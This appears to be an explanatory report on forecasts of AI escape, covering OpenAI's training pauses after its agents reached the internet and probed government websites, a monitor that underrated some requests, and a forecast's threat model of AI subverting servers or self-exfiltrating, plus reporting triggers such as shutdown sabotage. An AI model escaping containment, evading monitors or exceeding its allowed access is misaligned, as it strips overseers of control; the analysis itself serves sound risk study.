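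OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from 20 September, the day a research model reached a public chatbot, to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. This pause was broader than the first. According to *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), OpenAI stopped all tool-using training, evaluation and other runs of its most capable models. It kept using models to test its safeguards. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Neither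 pause seems to have affected the models OpenAI was already selling.

Before restarting, OpenAI planned to put two independent blocks on the route the model had used, improve detection and have testers look for ways around the new measures. It also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved. Training had already penalised that model for this kind of behaviour without preventing it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports OpenAI's statement on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, and no longer allowed internet access in frontier training.

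OpenAI stopped internal use as well as training, which reduced both the state hazard of its research models and the step hazard of building new ones. Such measures address the kind of breach seen so far, which has nearly always happened in training or testing. The delay itself achieved little. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 7% in the 11 days OpenAI says the pause lasted, and by about 19% in the four weeks from 25 September to the announcement of 23 October. Most of the benefit therefore had to come from the repairs, but those made around the first pause did not prevent the breach that led to the second.

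That record makes it important to have evidence that a restart is safe. OpenAI allowed the September experiment on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring detected it in this run, but a review of the logs found other internet requests that the monitor had rated less serious than they were. Zinner points out that the company that suffered the failure also decides when it is safe to continue. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, regards containment failures as engineering problems that laboratories can find and fix, though he wants them to put far more effort into checking and welcomes outside auditors. Zinner asks whether those auditors would see the evidence before a restart or only afterwards.

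OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon. Its rivals have not matched it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. Gan's results suggest that coordination would be worth the trouble, because a pause by one company mostly makes that company safer while the others continue to take their own steps.

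### The rival's clock

Even a pause that bound every American company would create a new deadline, the point at which China catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in America. Gan's 12-month deadline comes from this estimate.

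There are good reasons to take that deadline seriously. If a less careful developer builds the same system a year later, the pause has only delayed the danger, and the more cautious country has lost its influence over what happens next. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that the United States can probably gain only a year or so unless China also regulates. The deadline also matters politically. In September, President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

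But the year is a forecast about what other people will do, and several things could change it. China might slow down too, since it also has reasons to want safe AI development, and Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. American companies could also start again if China came close, so the United States could reconsider the pause when the year ended and would not necessarily have lost the race by then. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments. If these companies race ahead with poor security, China might obtain the results almost immediately. Slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

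The group's figures also suggest that a slowdown would use up the lead more slowly than a halt. If China would need 12 months to make up four to eight months of progress, it would be progressing at between a third and two thirds of America's present speed. American companies that slowed to the same speed would keep roughly their current lead. But China would probably move somewhat faster than that, because it could learn from newer American models.

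An international agreement could remove the deadline or at least move it much further away. The AI Futures Project thinks one could gain years, perhaps decades, and Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such an agreement would take longer to negotiate and need stronger inspections. It would also leave much computing power unused for capability research, so a very fast takeoff might follow if it collapsed. To discourage this, the group proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power.

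Governments can do much of the preparation before a pause begins. They can choose auditors, settle what those auditors may see and practise checking how companies use their chips, without giving up any of the lead. The policy institute IFP supports some of this preparation, although it thinks that the effects of automating AI research are poorly understood and that nobody should take the decision to slow progress lightly. A government that began this work only after ordering a halt would spend part of its year on it.

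## Where do published countdowns get their numbers?

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, and it treats that figure as approximate. The campaign site DitchAI counts down to an exact day, 9 October 2027, which it calls the "point of no return". On 5 December 2026, its timer had 308 days left.

DitchAI explains how it got the date. The figures come from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. AI 2027 is a fictional story about a race between OpenBrain, which stands for the leading American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. Dean's projections follow the story's "racing" branch.

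### From 400 hours to 9 October

Dean measures AI hacking ability with a "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of *T* if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five time *T*, without using more time or money than the team. METR's time horizon is similar but compares the AI with one person.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's hacking horizon is 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December. DitchAI puts the point of no return at 3,000 hours and assumes that the horizon grows by the same percentage every day between those two dates:

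1. Over the whole period, the horizon grows by a factor of 200,000/400 = 500.
2. To reach 3,000 hours, it has to grow by a factor of 3,000/400 = 7.5.
3. At a constant rate of growth, that takes ln 7.5 / ln 500, or about 32.4%, of the period.
4. From 31 August to 31 December is 122 days, and 32.4% of that is between 39 and 40 days, which leads to 9 October.

Dean gives only the months. If the two figures applied to the first day of each month instead of the last, the same calculation would give 9 September.

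Citing the AI 2027 website, DitchAI also says that the whole timeline could run about five times faster or slower, which would put the date anywhere from February 2027 to late 2030. (These limits fit a calculation that starts on 1 January 2027 and divides or multiplies the 281 days to 9 October by five, giving about 56 or 1,405 days.) The timer doesn't show this range. DitchAI calls 9 October the median estimate, but Dean gives a single value for each date, not a distribution from which to take a median.

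### Where the 3,000 hours come from

The threshold comes from a poll of ten people at an online session on AI security in January 2025. The organisers asked them to imagine an AI doing automated research in a data centre at security level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND. A data centre at this level can withstand standard operations by state-backed hackers with budgets of up to about $10 million. The organisers then asked how long a hacking problem the AI would have to be able to solve before it could take control of its own servers. The published answer is 271 days. The answer for copying itself out of the data centre past human protections is 303 days. Dean rounds both to about a year, or 3,000 hours.

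Dean doesn't publish the spread of the answers, so a reader can't tell whether the ten people agreed or differed by a factor of a hundred. The conversion to hours is also imprecise. A year of eight-hour days with no days off comes to 2,920 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, counts a working year as 2,000 hours. If the 303 days meant work around the clock, the threshold would be about 7,300 hours.

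These differences barely change the date. A threshold of 2,000 hours would bring it forward by eight days, and one of 7,300 would delay it by about two and a half weeks. Even a threshold ten times as high would delay it by only six or seven weeks, because by then OpenBrain's hacking horizon doubles every two weeks. The date may look robust only because the assumed growth is so fast.

### What would happen when the timer reaches zero?

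Dean defines three ways in which an AI could defeat the people running it:

- **Partial subversion:** the AI controls enough computers to run work that nobody monitors, and people can't regain control without shutting those computers down entirely.
- **Full subversion:** it controls a whole cluster, including the controls for switching the machines off, so people would have to intervene physically.
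- **Self-exfiltration:** it copies itself to any form of storage outside the places where its overseers intended it to stay.

Even self-exfiltration might not be an escape in the sense used so far, because a copy on a disk counts as self-exfiltration even if nobody ever runs it. People could still recover from partial subversion by switching the computers off. DitchAI counts partial subversion as loss of control, yet tells readers that when the countdown reaches zero "there's no going back".

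The forecast gives these chances of success for OpenBrain's best internal model:

| | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | 4% | 30% |

Interpolating between the two columns gives a rough estimate of the forecast's odds for 9 October. An attempt at partial subversion would have slightly less than an even chance of success, and an attempt at self-exfiltration about one chance in ten. So if the scenario came true exactly and the AI tried to copy itself out that day, it would probably fail. Neither figure includes the chance that the AI makes an attempt.

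The odds of self-exfiltration are low partly because Dean adjusted the poll's answers. Dean read the poll as implying that DeepCent's December 2027 model, with a horizon of 4,000 hours, would have a 50% chance of escaping. Dean reduced this to 10% because in the scenario both companies reach security level 5 by then, meaning their defences can withstand the most capable states. DitchAI uses the threshold without this adjustment, so better security would not change its date.

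DitchAI explains the point of no return in terms of AI autonomy, people's poor understanding of AI goals, and the lack of any law that could pause training, but its calculation uses only hacking skill. If governments signed a treaty tomorrow, the timer would still run out on 9 October unless someone changed it by hand.

### A growth rate from a story

The next table shows OpenBrain's hacking horizon in the forecast and the doubling time it implies for each period. The last column shows how many times faster AI research goes at the end of each period because AI is helping.

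| Period | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time | Research speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 10 to 50 minutes | 5.2 months | 1.3 times |
| December 2025 to December 2026 | 50 minutes to 5 hours | 4.6 months | 2 times |
| December 2026 to April 2027 | 5 to 24 hours | 1.8 months | 5 times |
| April to August 2027 | 24 to 400 hours | 1 month | 25 times |
| August to December 2027 | 400 to 200,000 hours | 2 weeks | 1,000 times |

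The figures up to 2026 have some connection to data. Dean starts from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours. In the forecast, AI solves all of them by December 2026. Competition problems are easier than real ones because their designers make sure a solution exists. Dean assumes a real task would take a team about five tries at different approaches, and so divides the 25 hours on Cybench by five to get a hacking horizon of five hours.

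Cybench can't measure progress beyond that point. Dean extends the horizon by assuming that hacking ability rises with the speed of AI research, which the scenario multiplies by 500 during 2027. This step produces the two-week doubling time behind DitchAI's date. The date therefore depends on a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and sharply accelerates it, and has no independent support.

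The starting point of that acceleration doesn't look absurd. The scenario has a factor of 2 for December 2026, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project inferred in November, though the two measures may not match exactly. The factor would have to reach 5 by April to stay on the scenario's path.

### What researchers have measured since

The forecast's growth rate up to 2026 agrees well with later measurements. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, describes June 2025 measurements showing a doubling time of roughly five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a 2026 study by the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The study tested ten professional security experts for comparison.

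The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate three months earlier. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and both models solved nearly all of the long tasks.

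The horizons themselves are harder to compare. In mid-2025, Peters found that the best models could solve half the tasks that take an expert six minutes, while the forecast implied about 22 minutes at that time. By early 2026, Lyptus found about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the forecast implied a little over one hour. But the forecast's hour is an hour of work by five people, which could be as much as five and a half hours for one person, so the measured figure may still have been below the forecast. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also reports that GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours when it retried its failed tasks with five times the text budget. That exceeds even the larger forecast figure, though some of the gain may come from having a second try.

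The newest result comes from a break-in test rather than a time horizon. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and that AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

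Those 15.4 hours are the model's running time, so they can't go directly into a calculation like DitchAI's. The test conditions also made the task easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A well-run data centre would have people looking for an AI that was trying to leave.

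The forecast has held up fairly well so far, and may even have been too cautious about 2026. This is some reason to take its authors seriously, but it lends little support to the date in October, because a steady doubling every five months or so would have produced the same record and led to a very different date.

### How far the date can move

To get from five hours to 3,000 by 9 October 2027, the hacking horizon would have to double about nine times in a little over nine months. METR's software horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace the same growth takes

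3.6 × log₂(3,000/5) ≈ 33 months

and the horizon passes 3,000 hours around September 2029. The next table gives the result for other assumptions.

| Horizon in December 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Shrinks to two weeks, as in the scenario | October 2027 |
| 50 hours | 3.6 months | September 2028 |
| 5 hours | 3.6 months | September 2029 |
| 5 hours | 4.7 months, AISI's estimate of February | July 2030 |
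| 5 hours | 5.7 months, Lyptus's estimate | May 2031 |

The dates after the first are illustrations and shouldn't replace DitchAI's on a timer. They combine doubling times measured for individual experts with a starting point that Dean defined for teams. They also assume a constant rate, while growth in METR's figures for software has been speeding up. If AI research accelerates as much as the AI Futures Project now expects, the true date would be earlier than these.

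Extending a line this far also assumes that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this on METR's software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship was close to the regular one that METR assumes, but no data exist for tasks anywhere near 3,000 hours. If hacking tasks behave the same way, some of the growth of 2025 was unusually easy, and a trend that includes it will predict dates that are too early.

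This also makes the timer hard to check. To find out whether an AI has a 3,000-hour hacking horizon, researchers would need a set of problems that each take five top professionals about a year and a half of full-time work. The predicted date could pass without anyone being able to tell whether the AI had crossed the threshold.

### Clocks that give no date

The two best-known clocks avoid this problem by not predicting anything. IMD, a business school, launched the AI Safety Clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight, which IMD (2024) calls "a symbolic representation". Over the next year, IMD (2025) moved the clock to 20 minutes, including a single move of four minutes. It has stood at 18 minutes since March 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, when IMD (2026) cited the spread of AI agents in business and the growing military use of AI.

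IMD's team sets the clock using expert judgment and its own dashboard, which follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. The team considers both the abilities of AI systems and what governments and companies are doing to regulate them. IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) explains that new guardrails move the clock away from midnight. For example, the EU's AI Act moved it back, and the veto of a safety bill in California moved it forward. Because the dashboard is proprietary, outsiders can't recalculate the reading or check how many minutes a law moved it.

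The clock's minutes can't be converted into a meaningful date, because nobody has defined how much risk or time a minute represents. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around September 2028. Using only the last six months of that period, when it moved two minutes, gives September 2030 instead. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page states that the project does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, and compares trying to predict it to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. But *AI on the brink* opens by saying that the clock is "ticking down" to the moment when AI could slip beyond our control.

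IMD modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which started in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved it four seconds forward to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. ITWeb lists the reasons as nuclear tensions, climate change, failing international cooperation and the rapid development of AI. A reader therefore can't tell how much of that setting reflects AI, let alone the risk of an AI escaping.

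The Doomsday Clock has also moved backwards eight times, and in 1991 it stood at 17 minutes to midnight. The time left on a real countdown can grow only if someone revises the forecast. The clock's setting is closer to a hazard rate, which can rise and fall as the world becomes more or less dangerous. The *Bulletin* moves the hands forward when its experts think the situation is worse than when they last set the clock. They aren't predicting that catastrophe will come sooner by any particular amount, and the method doesn't justify reading a four-second move as a 4% or 5% increase in risk.

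DitchAI's timer has one advantage over these clocks. It gives a date and shows the arithmetic, so a critic can find the weak step and replace it. Nobody can do that with a reading of 18 minutes or 85 seconds to midnight, and no event short of the catastrophe that midnight represents would show that either reading was wrong.

### What an honest forecast of escape would state

A forecast of escape should name an event that people could recognise if it happened, such as "a model copies its weights to computers outside its developer's control and runs there for at least a week". "Point of no return" is too vague. The forecast should also name the system, which might be one model that never changes or every model a company will train by 2030. Finally, it should state the conditions, such as how good the security is, how many copies run, what access they have and whether developers slow down.

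Dean's forecast already does much of this. Its 30% figure for December 2027 applies to a defined event, to OpenBrain's best model and to a data centre at security level 5. To turn it into a probability of escape, a forecaster would still need to estimate how likely the scenario is and how likely the model is to try. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the racing branch has a 20% chance of happening and that the model then has a 50% chance of making one serious attempt. The chance of self-exfiltration along this route would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. Other routes and further attempts would add to it.

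The answer should be a probability distribution over time that leaves some chance that the event never happens. A forecaster might give a 2% chance of an escape by the end of 2027, 8% by the end of 2029 and 20% by the end of 2035, assuming developers keep their current security. (These numbers are invented too.) The forecaster would also have to say how the figures would change if security improved or if AI research sped up tenfold.

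*The Customer Is the Builder* shows how to present the simpler kind of projection that DitchAI relies on. The paper extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working day, week, month or year. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different selections of models and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. It labels the dates an extrapolation and warns that the range leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. AISI is even more cautious about its own hacking data, which it says do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

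## Does countdown language lead to better decisions?

An honest forecast of escape is a range of probabilities, which is hard to use as a slogan. Campaigners might reasonably prefer a single date if it got people to act in time. Climate campaigners have used deadlines this way for years, and the fullest debate about whether deadlines work is about climate change. Experiments on deadlines in messages about AI are few and recent.

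### The case for naming a date

Suppose a company needs 12 months to secure its data centres, and the first model able to break out of them is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 36 months. If work starts today, the model has a one in three chance of arriving before the work is done. If work starts in six months, the chance is one in two. A company that waits for proof that such a model exists is certain to be late. The company can work this out without a deadline, though it may take a deadline to persuade it to start.

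Waiting for proof is reasonable when people can repair the damage afterwards. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, told Japanese television that any irreversible damage AI does is very bad, whether or not it leads to extinction (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026). If an escape might be permanent, proof could come too late to act on.

Deadlines also concentrate attention. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, applies the work of Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of time or money focus on whatever seems to matter most. They call this benefit a "focus dividend", but it comes with "tunnelling", in which people neglect anything that seems less urgent. For example, a laboratory with a deadline for stopping models from copying their weights might neglect its agents' permissions.

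### The twelve-year climate deadline

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that global warming would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate, with a central estimate of about 2040. Headline writers announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. They had taken the earliest year in the range and treated a temperature estimate as a deadline for preventing disaster.

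Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, accept that the slogan may have increased the sense of urgency, and they cite the youth climate movement as evidence. But they expect several kinds of harm:

- People may stop trusting climate scientists if the date passes without a visible disaster. Most effects of warming are gradual or intermittent, so there is no cliff edge in 2030.
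- Politicians may extend the deadline instead of meeting it. They could decide that a temporary overshoot doesn't count, or cool the planet by solar geoengineering without cutting emissions. That would only borrow time, and the world would have to repay it by removing carbon on a large scale.
- Governments may use talk of an emergency to justify risky technology or more authoritarian rule.
- The message may appeal mainly to people who are already worried and alienate the rest.

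Developers could extend an AI deadline just as easily by raising the level of capability they count as dangerous. An emergency could also prompt a race, since a government that believed superintelligence was two years away might rush to build it before a rival did, leaving less time for safety work.

The climate writer Genevieve Guenther replied to Asayama and colleagues in two Twitter threads, which Dierickx (2019) republished in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?* She accused them of misreading the newspaper article they cited. She read the 12 years as the time available to cut emissions, and the IPCC had indeed found that emissions must fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. She also rejected the charge of fatalism, writing that "Deadlines themselves don't lead to despair" and that despair comes from the sense that people will miss them. She saw no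 chance of meeting the target without a deadline.

Guenther usefully distinguishes a deadline for action from a date for disaster. If governments miss a deadline for cutting emissions, scientists can still explain what harm the delay will cause, but a prediction of disaster by a certain day fails if the disaster hasn't happened by then. DitchAI's date of 9 October 2027 is a prediction of disaster, although the site uses it to call for action.

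Deadlines for action also cause trouble when they pass. Guenther wrote that emissions had to peak by 2022 for any hope of stopping at 2°C, but global emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2022. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) looks back at a 2017 essay in *Nature* that gave the world three years, warning that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions even remained level beyond 2020. When the three years ended, anyone who had taken the essay literally could conclude that the goals were lost or that the warning was exaggerated. DanvilleSanRamon (2020) reports that Jesse Reynolds, a policy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, also worries that each missed deadline damages credibility. But neither Asayama and colleagues nor Guenther measured whether the 12-year slogan changed anyone's trust or behaviour.

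People who warn about AI have also set dates that passed without catastrophe. According to a Guardian review quoted by Currier (2025), Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", though the reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists older failures, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's warning in 1979 that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. These failures are a good reason to distrust people who confidently predict catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about the danger of AI itself, partly because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

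### What experiments have found

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closest to testing a countdown about AI. In March 2024 they gave three groups of Americans a text in which experts predicted that AI would replace workers in many professions, varying only the year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no timeline. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which includes the study's abstract, the 2,440 participants were generally no more worried about losing jobs when the date was closer. Closer dates also didn't increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

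If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Comparing two such groups would usually detect a small difference of 0.16 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. The study is therefore good evidence that closer dates don't have a large effect, at least when people read one short text.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because participants found it more believable. This doesn't establish that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, since two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. But the explanation is plausible. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though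 the relationship was weak. A near date may make such people doubt whoever gives it.

Another common objection is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI already does. Lennard (2026) makes this case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointing to data centres and AI weapons. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risk, about AI's present effects on society or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about future disasters, but participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms, as Neuroscience News explains in *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. This is fairly strong evidence about ordinary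 readers' concerns, but legislators have limited time, and a bill on extinction could still displace one on data centres.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of a countdown to an AI's escape. A good one would show some people a timer and others the same risk as a probability, then question both groups again after the timer's end date. It should also measure what people do, as Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did in a study of AI and jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded signatures on real online petitions as well as opinions.

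### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported him. Paul Christiano, who had once argued for a gradual takeoff, also warned of irreversible loss of control, as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Tang responded a week later with the essay *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Their statements about timing and probability differ considerably.

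| Who | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | By the end of the decade | None given; it "could" happen |
| Hubinger | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | "In the next few years" | None given; it "could" happen |
| Christiano | "The very near term" | "Meaningful risk", without a number |
| Tang | No date | Repeats Hubinger's figure |

The claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 combines Coxon's date with Hubinger's number, and neither of them wrote it. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, about a third of it, or 3.3 percentage points, would fall before the end of 2029. Hubinger may well think that the risk is higher than 10%, or concentrated in the early years, but the post doesn't give a figure for 2030.

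Coxon's warning was also conditional. According to a Fox News summary quoted by The Daily Wire (2026), self-improving AI might be able to seize control of the world this decade, but only if nobody slows development down. A CNN headline shortened this to how AI "could kill all humans by 2030". None of these people claimed that an existing system would escape after a fixed time. Axios commented that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, and that warnings this vague were "impossible to validate or appraise".

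An uneventful decade would count less against Hubinger's statement than against a deadline, because someone who gives extinction a 10% chance also gives a 90% chance that it won't happen. This protects the forecaster from ridicule but also makes the estimate hard to check. Estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". A percentage can therefore convey false precision, as a deadline can.

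Tang's title refers to a clock, but the essay treats the time left as something people can extend. Tang calls for shared international rules, because a company that stops alone lets its rivals pull ahead. Until those rules exist, Tang recommends using small models for everyday tasks and keeping more than one person involved wherever AI is used. Readers can act on this advice without knowing a date, which matters if Fortune's reporter is right that doomsday posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

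The political scientist Ian Bremmer was more detached in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026), whose headline continues, "Depends on who you ask. (And when you ask them.)" This fairly describes both the probabilities and the dates, which forecasters often revise. In a video two days earlier, *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), Bremmer suggested that the risks dominating the headlines may not be the ones worth worrying about.

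Many people distrusted the warnings for reasons unrelated to their dates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that critics widely saw Hubinger's post as a blunder or as marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already described AI politics as swinging between alarm and enthusiasm. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he recommends discussing the risks soberly and admitting uncertainty, so that the case for caution outlasts these swings.

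In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) complains that the alarm rushed industry leaders into the "nonrational" step of slowing down within days of the headlines. The dates don't fit this account very well. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for international cooperation on the speed of AI development, and OpenAI had announced its first pause in August. Coxon's post may have hurried executives along, but they were already considering a slowdown.

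### Should rules depend on a date or an event?

A law can set a deadline without predicting when harm will occur. Tang cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and argues that companies switched refrigerants only once the treaty set an end date. Governments chose that date and could enforce it, so it didn't depend on a forecast of when the ozone layer would fail.

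Other rules take effect when something happens. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists the events that developers would have to report:

- ten or more deaths
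- $100 million in damage
- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario

Deaths and large losses are clear triggers, but they come late. Sabotage and concealment could give earlier warning, if anyone noticed them. The bill also exempts events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack, which the bill's sponsors cite, began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the gap.

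Company safety policies often use measured capability as the trigger. Anthropic, however, declared its threshold for AI-accelerated progress met in November based on expected progress. This lets protective work start sooner, but it makes the rule depend on a forecast again. Measurements can also be ambiguous. METR would say only that Anthropic's July models had "plausibly" crossed its early warning threshold for AI research.

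An invented example shows what happens under each of the two approaches when a forecast is wrong. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, the best model's horizon is now 27 hours, and protections take 12 months to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach the dangerous level in about 19 months. One law requires developers to finish the protections by month 19, and another requires them to start building when a model's horizon reaches 100 hours.

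| Horizons double every | Dangerous level reached | Protections under the date rule | Protections under the event rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | Month 9 | Month 19, over 9 months late | Month 15, 6 months late |
| 3.6 months, as forecast | Month 19 | Month 19, on time | Month 19, on time |
| 7.2 months | Month 38 | Month 19, 19 months early | Month 26, 12 months early |

The event rule makes smaller errors in both directions because it adjusts when the work starts. It can still start the work too late, because building takes a year however fast the models improve. To leave a full year at the fastest pace, the trigger would have to be about 10 hours, which the best public models have already passed. Even without a countdown, a developer who takes that pace seriously should therefore start now.

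An event rule also fails if nobody detects the event. OpenAI took 54 days to notice its agent's breach of the Australian statistics website, and a developer could delay a test if it expected to dislike the result. Regulators could reduce this problem by scheduling inspections by date and tying restrictions to events. For example, outside assessors might test every leading model each month and require stronger protections as soon as one crossed a threshold. Amodei promised on 12 September to keep outside evaluators permanently at Anthropic, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. These evaluators could make it harder to miss a crossed threshold or postpone a test, provided they can see the results and report them without the company's permission.
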